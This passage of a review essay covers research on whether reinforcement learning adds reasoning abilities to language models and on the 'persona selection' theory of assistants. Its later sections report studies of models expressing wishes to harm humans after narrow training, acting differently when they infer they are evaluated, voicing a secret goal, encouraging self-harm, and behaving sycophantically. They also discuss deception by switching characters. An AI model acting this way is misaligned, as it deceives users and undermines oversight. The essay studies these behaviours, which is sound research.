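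They also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through a training run on 2,000 competition problems. These are its scores in percent, with pass@1 before the slash and pass@256 after it:

| Training steps | Training problems | New problems from the same source | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
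| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

Pass@1 rose throughout training, while pass@256 ended about 5 points below where it started on new problems and less than 1 point below on MATH500. After 150 steps, the trained model was still slightly ahead of the base model on MATH500 at pass@256. So the base model does not always lead at large k, and in this run its lead grew with training.

The base model solved 23 of the 30 competition problems in AIME 2024 at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes good solutions more frequent but does not create new ones.

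One reason is that reinforcement learning has nothing to reward when every try fails. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem that it solves 2% of the time. There is an 85% chance that all eight are wrong. If they are, each scores zero after the algorithm subtracts the group's average, so the problem has no effect on the reward part of the update. Training on easier problems still changes the weights, and can reduce the model's 2% success rate on the hard problem to almost nothing.

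The loss of variety described in the previous section explains some of the decline, but not all of it. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k.

Distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on another model's reasoning, gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained on solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. It clearly beat its base model at every k tested. Distillation is a form of post-training, so the broad claim that post-training never adds abilities is probably wrong. The narrower claim about reinforcement learning can still be right, because there the model learns only from its own answers.

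### What the sharpening consists of

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 grade-school math problems from GSM8K that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong at temperature zero but got right after reinforcement learning. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model, it solved all 29 at least once.

That result is weaker than it sounds. The base model already solved these problems in 23.5% of tries on average, and its pass@4 was 60%. These were near misses, on which the model's most likely answer happened to be wrong. The finding explains where the gains on an easy benchmark came from, but it provides little evidence about problems that the base model almost never solves.

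Some of the measured gain came from formatting rather than mathematics. In a short run, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct mainly learned to put its answer in the format the grading program required. The share of answers that were both correct and in that format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, but when Du and colleagues ignored the format, the share of correct answers rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%.

Accuracy regardless of format rose more with longer training, from 30.0% to 40.8% after another 2,000 steps. Du and colleagues call this a modest but genuine improvement in reasoning. The increase does not show whether the model gained a new ability, since the success rate can rise by 11 points without the model solving any problem it could not solve before.

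They also tried adding worked examples to the prompt, which is a cheaper way to elicit an ability:

| Model and prompt | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base, no examples | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Base, with examples | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| After reinforcement learning, no examples | 76.0% | 61.4% |

A few examples gave nearly the whole benefit of reinforcement learning on the easier benchmark, but only about a third of it on the harder one. The rest of the benefit could come from drawing out existing abilities more effectively or from adding new ones, and accuracy on a single try cannot distinguish the two. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the first explanation, reporting that training changed the model's outputs but not its internal signals of arithmetic error.

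### Evidence that training can extend the boundary

Critics of the sharpening view have argued that Yue and colleagues used the wrong score or too little training. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) reviews several replies. In one, researchers counted an answer only if the reasoning behind it was valid, and found that RLVR did improve this stricter pass@k. In another, researchers trained for longer on more varied tasks and argued that this let the model solve new problems. The paper itself argues that the base model overtakes the trained one because of how training has moved probability between problems, and that this does not show that the base model sets an absolute ceiling.

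Zhai and colleagues suspected that the answer might differ for agents, which act in several rounds and use what they find in each to plan the next. To answer "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", an agent must first search for the director's name and then search for that person. If it can search only once, more tries will not help. They therefore defined pass@(k,T), the chance of at least one success in k tries with at most T rounds each.

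Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions with a search tool, once by reinforcement learning and once by imitating expert solutions. They then tested the models on 100 new two-step questions, allowing 64 tries of up to five rounds each. The starting model solved 77, the model trained by reinforcement learning 81, and the imitation model 73. On a single try, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 33.5%, slightly below the starting model's 36.3%. It took the lead only with more tries, which is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found.

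But the difference is small. The trained model solved five questions that the starting model missed and missed one that the starting model solved. If training had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, the two models also disagreed on six, each solving three that the other missed. Failing 64 times also does not show that a model cannot solve a question, because a model with a 1% chance of success per try will fail all 64 tries 53% of the time.

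The comparison with imitation is more convincing. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitation model missed, and missed only one that the imitation model solved. A split this uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. The imitation model's searches had also become much less varied, with about 15 different search sequences per question, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 after reinforcement learning.

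Even Zhai and colleagues say that the training reweights strategies the starting model already had. That model had already been post-trained before the experiment, so the result concerns what further training adds to a tuned model.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tackled the problem of groups in which every answer fails. Their method has three steps, which they repeated three times:

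1. Sample 256 answers to each training problem and sort the problems by how many tries the model needs.
2. Choose 20 hard problems, ten that the model first solves after slightly more than 32 tries and ten that lie just beyond the 256-try budget, and fine-tune the model on a stronger model's worked solutions to them.
3. Run ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty.

Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. In 538 cases, a starting model failed to solve a problem within 256 tries. The trained models solved 226 of these, but failed in 38 cases that the starting models had solved.

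The gain is large, but it is not clear that reinforcement learning caused it. Using the teacher's solutions adds a small amount of distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found could extend the range of problems a model solves, and the main comparison doesn't test the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning. At least three of the five "base" models had also already been post-trained. One of them, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, solved only 16.7% of the AIME 2024 problems in 256 tries, while an ordinary Llama chat model solved 53.3%. This odd result suggests a problem with the set-up, such as a length limit that cut off long answers. The best evidence comes from Qwen2.5-7B, a real base model. Its pass@256 on AIME 2024 rose from 40.0% to 52.2% with the new method and fell to 26.7% with ordinary RLVR.

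Two later papers suggest how both sides could be partly right. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that gains at pass@1 come with losses at larger k. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that a model can learn to solve hard problems it couldn't solve before, but forgets how to solve some easy ones. The forgetting hides the progress on subjects the model has trained on heavily, but there is less forgetting on other subjects, and pass@k can rise.

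### Two opening tokens

If reinforcement learning mostly makes existing behaviour more frequent, researchers should be able to trigger that behaviour directly in the base model. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) did this in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* by fixing the first two tokens of the answer.

They had noticed that half of Olmo-3-7B's correct answers on MATH-500 began with a full stop and a blank line, which the tokenizer treats as one token. Only 14% of its wrong answers did. To test whether the opening mattered, they split the probability of an answer into two parts:

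$$p(c, y \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, c)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $c$ is the opening of the answer and $y$ is the rest. A model may continue well from a certain opening but rarely generate that opening itself. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote the opening themselves and had the base model continue from it, without changing the model's weights.

To find a good opening, the researchers listed the 20 openings the model was most likely to use. For each one, they sampled 16 answers to 30 practice problems, then chose the opening whose answers agreed with each other most, so the method needs no answer key. For Olmo, it chose a full stop and blank line followed by "Okay", which was within 1.1 points of the best of 500 openings. For Qwen3-14B, it chose "Alright" followed by a comma.

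| Model on MATH-500 | Accuracy on one try |
|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, no fixed opening | 42% |
| Olmo-3-7B, fixed opening | 78% |
| Olmo-3-7B after reinforcement learning | 75% |
| Qwen3-14B, no fixed opening | 72% |
| Qwen3-14B, fixed opening | 87% |

The same openings worked on three other mathematics benchmarks. They also helped Olmo, but not Qwen, with programming. The opening contains no hint about the problem and no instruction to reason. Olmo wrote a long solution after it and often checked its work, whereas after "Answer" it tended to give a short answer straight away.

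Longer answers are only part of the explanation. The fixed opening raised the average length from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700. But some other openings led to answers twice that long and scored below the model's normal 42%. When Wang and colleagues cut all answers off at the same length, the "Okay" answers were still better at cutoffs of 1,000 tokens or more.

Reinforcement learning also made the same openings more likely. In 300 training steps, it raised the probability of Olmo's opening from 0.14 to 0.65 and Qwen's from 0.04 to 0.58. Wang and colleagues then compared the next-token probabilities of the base and trained models on the same text. The probabilities differed most at the first two tokens and were mostly similar after that. When the base Olmo model continued from openings written by the trained one, it matched the trained model's accuracy. When the researchers used a fixed opening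 from the start of reinforcement learning, further training added little. In these runs, reinforcement learning mostly taught the models how to begin their responses.

### Turning "chicken" into a cue

The effect probably came from Olmo's mid-training data, which contain many reasoning traces written by other AI models. "Okay" is the first word in 83% of these traces. To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues edited the data and repeated mid-training from the same checkpoint, with 10 billion tokens in the same order.

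In one version of the data, researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout. When made to begin its answers with "Chicken", a model trained on this data scored 37.2% on MATH-500 and 60.6% on GSM8K. A model trained on the unedited data scored 2.4% and 2.2% with the same opening. In one case, the model trained on unedited data invented a problem about chicken nuggets, while the other model solved the problem it had been given. The model trained on edited data still used "chicken" for the bird or the food elsewhere. All these scores are lower than the earlier ones because the released model had ten times as much mid-training. A full-length run showed the same effect at higher accuracy.

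After the edit, the model almost never chose "Okay" unprompted, but the word still worked when supplied, with a score of 38.3%. It had already improved accuracy before mid-training began, so the association must have come partly from earlier data. To break that association, the team also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents. The model then responded to "Okay" by writing a new question, and its accuracy fell to 0.2%.

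The same method works for instructions. After the team replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data, the prompt "Think duck duck goose" raised accuracy to 17%, from 6% without the edit. "Think step by step" scored 15% on the same model. Such an instruction therefore works at least partly because of the kind of text it appeared with in training, regardless of what the words mean.

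These edits are unusually good evidence because they change one feature of the data and keep the rest of the training the same. But Olmo's base model learned much of this behaviour by imitating other AI models' reasoning traces, as models do when they are distilled in post-training. If its developers had saved those traces for supervised fine-tuning, the same experiment would have shown post-training adding the ability.

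Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, a model on which other researchers have also reported only limited gains from reinforcement learning. They tested reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model and acknowledge that longer, multi-stage pipelines may add abilities that no opening can elicit.

### How far the results reach

With enough tries, a model can get correct answers by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would find the right answer within 1,024 tries on 64% of problems, or about 19 of 30. That makes a base model's score of 23 of 30 less impressive. Real models do not guess evenly across the range, but we cannot tell from the score alone that they reasoned.

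Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses could explain the base models' results. They removed AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer without working, then read its solutions to the hardest remaining ones. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. On the hardest GSM8K problems, it had one for 24 of 25. The starting models also caught up on programming, where guessing is almost useless because a program must pass a set of tests, although those models had already been through some post-training. Lucky guesses therefore probably inflate the base models' scores without explaining the whole pattern. The hand checks cover few problems, though, and the margins at large k are often only a few points.

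The choice of models is a more serious limitation. Most of these experiments used Qwen models with at most 32 billion weights, and many used models with 7 billion or fewer. Qwen2.5-Math answers bare questions unusually well for a base model, as the tests of different prompts showed, and Olmo 3 had already been trained on reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning can add less to such models. A base model trained only on ordinary text might gain more from it, or might succeed so rarely that the training never gets started.

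The training runs were also small. Yue and colleagues' longest controlled run had 450 steps on 2,000 problems. They left open whether much more training would let the model overtake its base model. Zhai and colleagues used 200 problems. Even the non-profit team behind Olmo 3 Think used over 100,000 prompts, and leading companies have far larger budgets.

Scale could change the answer as well as the size of the effect, because reinforcement learning samples from the current model, not the original base. Suppose a task has ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, so it completes the whole task about once in ten billion tries. If training on shorter tasks raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model will complete the long task 35% of the time. This is sharpening in the strict sense, because the base model could already do each step some of the time. But it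 would not have completed the whole task in any realistic number of tries, so in practice the trained model has a new ability.

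## Is the assistant a character the base model could already play?

The assistant is to a large extent a character the base model could already play. Post-training gives a model a steady character as well as more reliable abilities, and most of the evidence suggests that it builds this character from people, fictional figures and traits the base model could already write. It is much less clear whether the character accounts for everything a finished assistant does.

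### From simulators to personas

A model that continues a story has to predict what the people in it will do. In one story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues argue that writing this requires modeling what both characters want and believe. They call such a character, real or fictional, a persona.

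They don't claim the idea is original. They cite Andreas (2022) and "Simulators" (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, for the notion of a persona, and they also credit Shanahan and colleagues (2023). According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), janus and Shanahan's team developed the view that a base model is a simulator that can produce a vast range of characters to suit the text so far. The same network might continue one prompt as a knowledgeable physician and another as a Shakespearean villain. On this view, a base model writes what some character would say in that document, and we should not take it for the network's own opinion.

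The persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah published in February 2026, extends this view to post-training. During pre-training, according to the theory, the network learns a probability distribution over personas. This includes several guesses about the character labelled "Assistant" in a dialogue, who might turn out to be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example then acts as evidence about that character. In symbols, if $h$ is a guess about the Assistant and training teaches the response $y$ to the request $x$, then

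$$P(h \mid x, y) \propto P(h)\,P(y \mid x, h)$$

Suppose the request is for a piece of code and the response contains a security hole that nobody asked for. With invented numbers:

| The Assistant is | Probability before | Chance of writing the hole | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.16 |
| Careless | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 | 0.32 |
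| Malicious | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.0030 | 0.53 |

One example makes the malicious programmer the most likely of the three, because the other two would so rarely write such code. In ordinary post-training, thousands of helpful answers instead make a helpful character more likely. The formula for reward training discussed earlier has the same Bayesian form, but it updates the probabilities of answers rather than characters.

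To predict what a finished assistant will do, Marks and colleagues therefore recommend asking what the Assistant, as a character, would do. They limit this advice in several ways:

- Post-training can still teach new abilities. No character in the pre-training text knows Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, so the model has to learn that the Assistant knows it.
- The Assistant need not be a single consistent character. A long prompt full of examples in which it complies with harmful requests can make a compliant Assistant more likely for the rest of that conversation.
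- A model can drop the character. Some assistants, told to repeat one word many times, eventually produce text that resembles their pre-training data.
- The character may not explain all of an assistant's behaviour. The theory leaves this open.

### Narrow training that changes the whole character

The theory's best-known support is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. As Marks and colleagues recount, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests. It then expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world, although the training data contained nothing of the kind. The theory's explanation, shown in the table above, is that insecure code is evidence of a malicious author, who would also say malicious things about other subjects.

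The same group found a similar effect without harmful content. They trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for example by saying there were 38 US states. A 19th-century writer would plausibly have written both the bird names and the number of states, and little else connects them.

Developers can prevent emergent misalignment by changing only the request in the training examples, a technique called inoculation prompting. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, the model learns to write the same code but does not become broadly misaligned. The theory explains this easily, since writing insecure code on request suggests obedience rather than malice. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require the idea of a character, is that the model may have learned to write bad code only when someone asks for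 it, and later prompts don't include that request.

An analysis of GPT-4o found an internal signal, which the researchers called a "toxic persona" feature, that was more active in misaligned versions of the model. Strengthening the feature increased the misaligned behaviour, and weakening it had the opposite effect. The feature was also active on pre-training documents that quoted morally questionable characters, so the training that produced the misalignment had apparently strengthened something the model already used to represent such characters. *Where is the Mind?* treats this "evil" character as a second privileged persona, alongside the assistant.

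A model can also learn to play a character from descriptions alone. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of a statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. In another experiment, researchers trained a model called Llama Nemotron on documents stating that Llama Nemotron adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to its code only during evaluations. The model then added type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. These results are hard to explain as imitation of example answers, and they are one reason developers have experimented with adding text about AI to pre-training.

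### Assistants that talk like people

When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". OpenAI's o3 has claimed that it ran code on its own MacBook Pro. Another Claude model, running a small vending machine shop, promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. Marks and colleagues attribute all three to the human personas the network draws on when it plays the Assistant. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter post for general readers, adds that human-like behaviour seems to be the default and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

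The phrase "our ancestors" is weak evidence that the model was representing a character. People wrote nearly all the explanations of sugar cravings in the training data, so the model could have just copied their wording. The mention of a blazer is stronger evidence, because selling snacks gives a model no reason to describe its clothes unless it is writing as a person.

Assistants draw on fictional AIs too. The researchers wrote the first sentence of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model went on to say that the goal was making paperclips. That goal is a stock example from stories and arguments about AI takeover, and post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded it. The result shows where the model gets its ideas about AI characters. It isn't evidence that Claude wants paperclips, because the researchers supplied the idea of a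 secret goal.

*Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models refuse some harmful requests. These refusals may likewise come from scrupulous assistants in ordinary text, or instead from ChatGPT transcripts in the training data.

### Features that still work after tuning

If post-training created the Assistant from scratch, the Assistant should need internal machinery that the base model lacks. Researchers can look for such machinery in a network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a text. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as sarcasm or a programming error.

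Marks and colleagues cite several studies in which a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model usually still worked on the post-trained version. The post-trained model also represents the Assistant with the same features it uses for other characters. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a feature for inner conflict was active both in stories about people facing ethical dilemmas and when Claude faced one itself. Features for chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa were often active during ordinary conversations with the model, so its Assistant is partly modelled on machines.

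The transfer is not perfect. One comparison found that under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. These features often concern refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions, or the markers that separate turns in a chat, and they could greatly affect how an assistant behaves. Marks and colleagues add that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to overestimate the share that is inherited.

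*Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that simple classifiers could detect emotion from the activations of base models as accurately as from those of tuned models. Tuning rearranged how the network encoded emotion but did not create the encoding. The paper presents this as direct support for the persona selection model. The result supports the claim that post-training reuses what pre-training produced. But a network needs to detect emotion to predict almost any novel or forum thread, so the same result would be likely even if the Assistant were not a character.

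### The Assistant Axis

A more specific test is to look for the Assistant among other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three post-trained models play 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and hive. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under five different instructions, giving 1,200 answers. The researchers averaged the activations from the answers in which the model really took on the role, so each role became a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They also recorded the model answering as itself.

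They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts at one end to evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The ordinary Assistant was almost at the very end of the range, only 3% of the way in from the edge. On the next nine directions, it was somewhere in the middle. The team defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between two averages:

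$$a = \bar{v}_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar{v}_{\text{roles}}$$

To check that this direction affects behaviour, they added multiples of it to a model's activations while the model was writing, a technique called steering. Steering away from the Assistant made the models more willing to adopt other identities, even inventing names and years of professional experience. Steering further often produced mystical, theatrical prose whatever the prompt. Steering towards the Assistant made models more likely to resist prompts that assigned them a role in order to get harmful answers.

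The axis seems to exist before post-training. Of the three models, Gemma 2 27B has a public base version, whose main directions of variation were nearly identical to those of the tuned version. Lu and colleagues found that steering base models toward the Assistant end of the axis mainly promoted helpful human types, such as consultants and coaches, and suppressed spiritual ones. Anthropic suggests that the Assistant may have inherited some properties from these human types.

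In the first of these tests, the base version of Gemma processed answers that the tuned version had written. Two networks with similar weights processed identical text, so some similarity was to be expected, and the shared directions might partly reflect writing style, such as how plain or flowery the prose was. Gemma 2 was also trained after ChatGPT's release, so its base version may have learned about assistants from chatbot transcripts. In that case, the axis would predate Gemma's post-training but not AI assistants. The steering result is better evidence that human characters are involved, because steering brought out consultants and coaches. Repeating both tests on a model trained only on text from before 2022 would help settle the matter.

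Post-training doesn't remove the other characters. In simulated conversations, coding tasks kept the models near the Assistant end of the axis, while talks with emotionally vulnerable users and discussions of the model's own nature moved them steadily away from it. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B presented itself as the user's romantic companion, then encouraged the user's thoughts of self-harm. When the team kept the activations within their normal range along the axis, the model no longer did this. The same restriction roughly halved harmful responses to role-based attacks without making the models less capable.

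Training may also change how a model plays characters in general. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compared the effects of assigning personas at different training stages. The effects usually kept their direction, but their sizes changed unevenly. A model could become more responsive to personas overall but less responsive to a particular attribute. Describing post-training as "selection" is therefore too simple if it suggests picking one character and leaving the rest unchanged.

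### Sycophancy before and after tuning

Two studies compare base and post-trained models on particular behaviours. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. It uses multiple-choice science questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user wrote something like "I believe the answer is (B)".

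The team used activation patching to find which attention heads were responsible. An attention head is a small component that moves information from one position in the text to another, and this model has 1,024 of them. The team ran each question without the user's opinion, saved one head's output, and inserted it into the run with the opinion. They then measured how far this restored the original answer, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete recovery).

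It revealed two groups of heads. Those in layers 17 and later retrieve the answer the model will give. A few heads in earlier layers carry the user's opinion, which biases that retrieval. Switching off a small number of these opinion heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on the plain questions.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the patching on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, with these results:

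| | Opinion heads | Answer heads |
|---|---|---|
| Shared between the two models' top tens | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of effects in the two models | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Average effect of the top ten, base model | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Average effect of the top ten, tuned model | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Most of the mechanism was already in the base model, and tuning strengthened the part that carries the opinion. The doubling in the table probably overstates the increase, because the top ten opinion heads are those with the largest effects in the tuned model, which favours heads that happened to grow. A line fitted through all the early heads has a slope of 1.33, which suggests an increase of about a third. For the late heads, the slope is 1.01, which suggests almost no increase.

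The base model had no convention for who "I" and "you" are, so the team replaced the user's opinion with the bare statement "The answer is (B)," which left no user to please. A document that states an answer will usually repeat it, so a base model that follows the statement is predicting well. Tuning seems to have turned this tendency to stay consistent with the text into deference to the user. That supports the view that post-training amplifies tendencies already in the base model, but it doesn't show that the base model contained a sycophantic character. The comparison also covers only one pair of models.

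### The same information, read differently

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked whether post-training changes what a model represents or how it uses those representations to answer. He compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion weights with their post-trained versions. The tasks included judging whether a German text was written by a human or an AI, and whether a negated statement, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", was true.

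To find out what a model represents, he trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from the activations. To find out what it answers, he compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible answer words. He scored both by sensitivity:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUC})$$

For the authorship task, AUC is the chance that a randomly picked AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly picked human text. The function $z$ converts this chance into standard deviations. A $d'$ of 0 is equivalent to guessing, and a $d'$ of 1 means the AI text gets the higher score in about 76% of pairs. A negative value means the human text tends to get the higher score.

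On authorship, the probes did well, with a median of 3.70 for summaries of textbook chapters. The models' answers were far worse, and post-training usually made them worse still. With the same plain prompt for both versions, sensitivity fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average. On negated statements, the probes were perfect in all six base models, but several of those models answered badly until post-training repaired them. Some of the scores for answers were:

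| Task | Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or AI? (textbook summaries) | Gemma 3 12B | 1.64 | 0.68 |
| Human or AI? (textbook summaries) | Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| True or false? (negated statements) | Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 (the maximum) |
| True or false? (negated statements) | OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| True or false? (negated statements) | Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

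The decline on authorship holds on average, but when Laubrock repeated the test with two other prompts, only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type got worse with all three.

He located the change by running the same prompt through the base model and the fine-tuned one, then swapping their activations at chosen positions halfway up the network. He used OLMo 2 and Apertus, which have public checkpoints from just after supervised fine-tuning, when most of the change had already happened. For authorship, swapping activations at the text itself had no effect. Swapping them at the question and answer cue after the text transferred the whole difference, so the base model judged like the fine-tuned one and the fine-tuned one judged like the base model. By that depth, the two models represented the text in much the same way but used it differently.

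The separation was less clear in lower layers. When he moved Apertus's activations at the text into the base model, they carried over between 22% and 46% of the authorship difference. In OLMo 2, the activations at the negated statement carried over up to 82% of the improvement. Fine-tuning had changed how that model represented a negated sentence, and the base model's upper layers could already use the new representation correctly. "Post-training changes the readout" therefore summarizes the authorship result well but explains only part of the negation result.

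The fine-tuning data may explain why one judgment improved and the other declined. OLMo 2's data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether something was true or false, but Laubrock found none about whether a text was by an AI. To test whether such examples matter, he fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 news articles correctly labelled as human or AI-written. Its sensitivity rose to 2.18 on articles from a local newspaper and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, while training with random labels left both near zero. On short chat messages, sensitivity fell to −0.58, because the features that distinguish AI news from human news indicate the opposite in chats. A small amount of training can thus determine how a model uses what it represents. The experiment did not reproduce the decline that followed the developers' own fine-tuning, so the cause of that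 decline is still unknown.

These results fit the persona selection model in one respect, since the tuned models mostly used representations they had inherited. But it is hard to see how the Assistant's character would explain the results, because nothing about a helpful, knowledgeable assistant suggests that it should be worse than a base model at recognising AI text. A simpler explanation is that the tuned models had practised some kinds of question and not others.

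### Is anything behind the character?

Even if the Assistant is a character, something else in the network might have aims of its own. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this. On one extreme view, called the "masked shoggoth" after a monster in horror fiction, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop doing so. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs the character, and any goals are only the character's.

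An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching characters. Suppose a model has learned to play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer then trains it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users even though neither character lies, so a test for signs of lying in the character might find nothing.

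Outside the chat format, post-trained models usually behave much like base models. Claude Opus 4.6 continued a plain-text request for a poem about cats as if the request were part of a data file. Marks and colleagues see this as evidence against a strong version of the shoggoth view, because an agent with its own goals should show them outside the chat format too.

One of their own experiments suggests the opposite. They wrote a user message promising Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it likes if a coin came up heads and a harmful task if it came up tails, and stopped the text just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, which varied the tasks and swapped heads and tails, it consistently favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer. The base model gave each side a probability of about 50%.

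The coin flip was in the user's turn, so the model was not speaking as the Assistant when it chose the result. A neutral simulator should have kept the coin fair. Post-training must therefore have changed more than how the model writes the Assistant, though this doesn't require a hidden agent. The Assistant's preferences may have spread to everything the model writes, or the model may have learned to write stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. The coin experiment gives some support to a commenter on the forum post *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, who argues that the distinction between a model and its personality matters less as the personality becomes more unified.

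### Training beyond any character in the text

The case for the theory depends partly on how much post-training a model has had. Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse existing characters because this is an easy way to fit the examples, and because a short post-training run teaches the model little that is new. They accept that the second reason will weaken as developers do more post-training. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any character. Programs that started from random weights and trained only by playing, without any human text, have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go.

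*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the theory for current models but argues that it will fail for superintelligent ones. No training text contains a real superintelligence, so a model that reinforcement learning pushes to that level would have to extrapolate from the Assistant it knows. People's values also change as they learn, but people learn differently from models, and the post argues that there is no reason to expect the two processes to produce the same values. It also points out that a model can learn to propose several answers, compare them and keep the best, a routine that has nothing to do with personas. The character can still affect which answers the model considers and how it ranks them.

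One commenter replies that motives developers have reinforced all along would probably persist, since a model never suddenly has to guess how a superintelligence behaves. On this view, the danger is a character that was only pretending to be good from the start. Neither side has experiments at the relevant scale. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the theory becoming a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they present this as an impression, not a measurement.

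### What could refute the theory?

One reader of the theory objected that its supporters could have explained the opposite results just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so if training on such code had left models otherwise harmless, supporters could have counted that as a success too.

The objection changes the main prediction in the invented example from earlier. If the chance that a careless programmer writes the security hole is 20% rather than 2%, the probabilities after one example become 4% for the honest character, 82% for the careless one and 14% for the malicious one. Carelessness is now the most likely explanation, but malice has still risen from 1% to 14%, and one of the researchers who proposed the theory replied that the increase over the original model is what matters. The same researcher noted that the flaws in the actual training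 data were blatant and often served no purpose. So the theory predicts the direction of the change, but the size depends on probabilities that nobody has measured. The objection is weaker against the bird names, and the objector largely conceded that case.

The theory's treatment of strange behaviour is a bigger problem. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its private reasoning, told the user it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. People rarely do this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to play a consistent character and failing. That may be right, but if human-like behaviour counts as evidence for the theory and other behaviour is explained as a failure to play the character, few observations could count against the theory. They also say that "persona" still needs a precise definition.

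Experiments could still separate the possibilities if researchers committed to predictions in advance. In one proposal, which builds on the case of Alice and Bob, researchers would train one model to lie in character and another to deceive by switching characters. They would then test whether a lie detector trained on the first model's activations also worked on the second. If it failed, they would have a form of deception that studying the Assistant's character alone could not reveal.

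## Does the text a model is pre-trained on shape how the finished assistant behaves?

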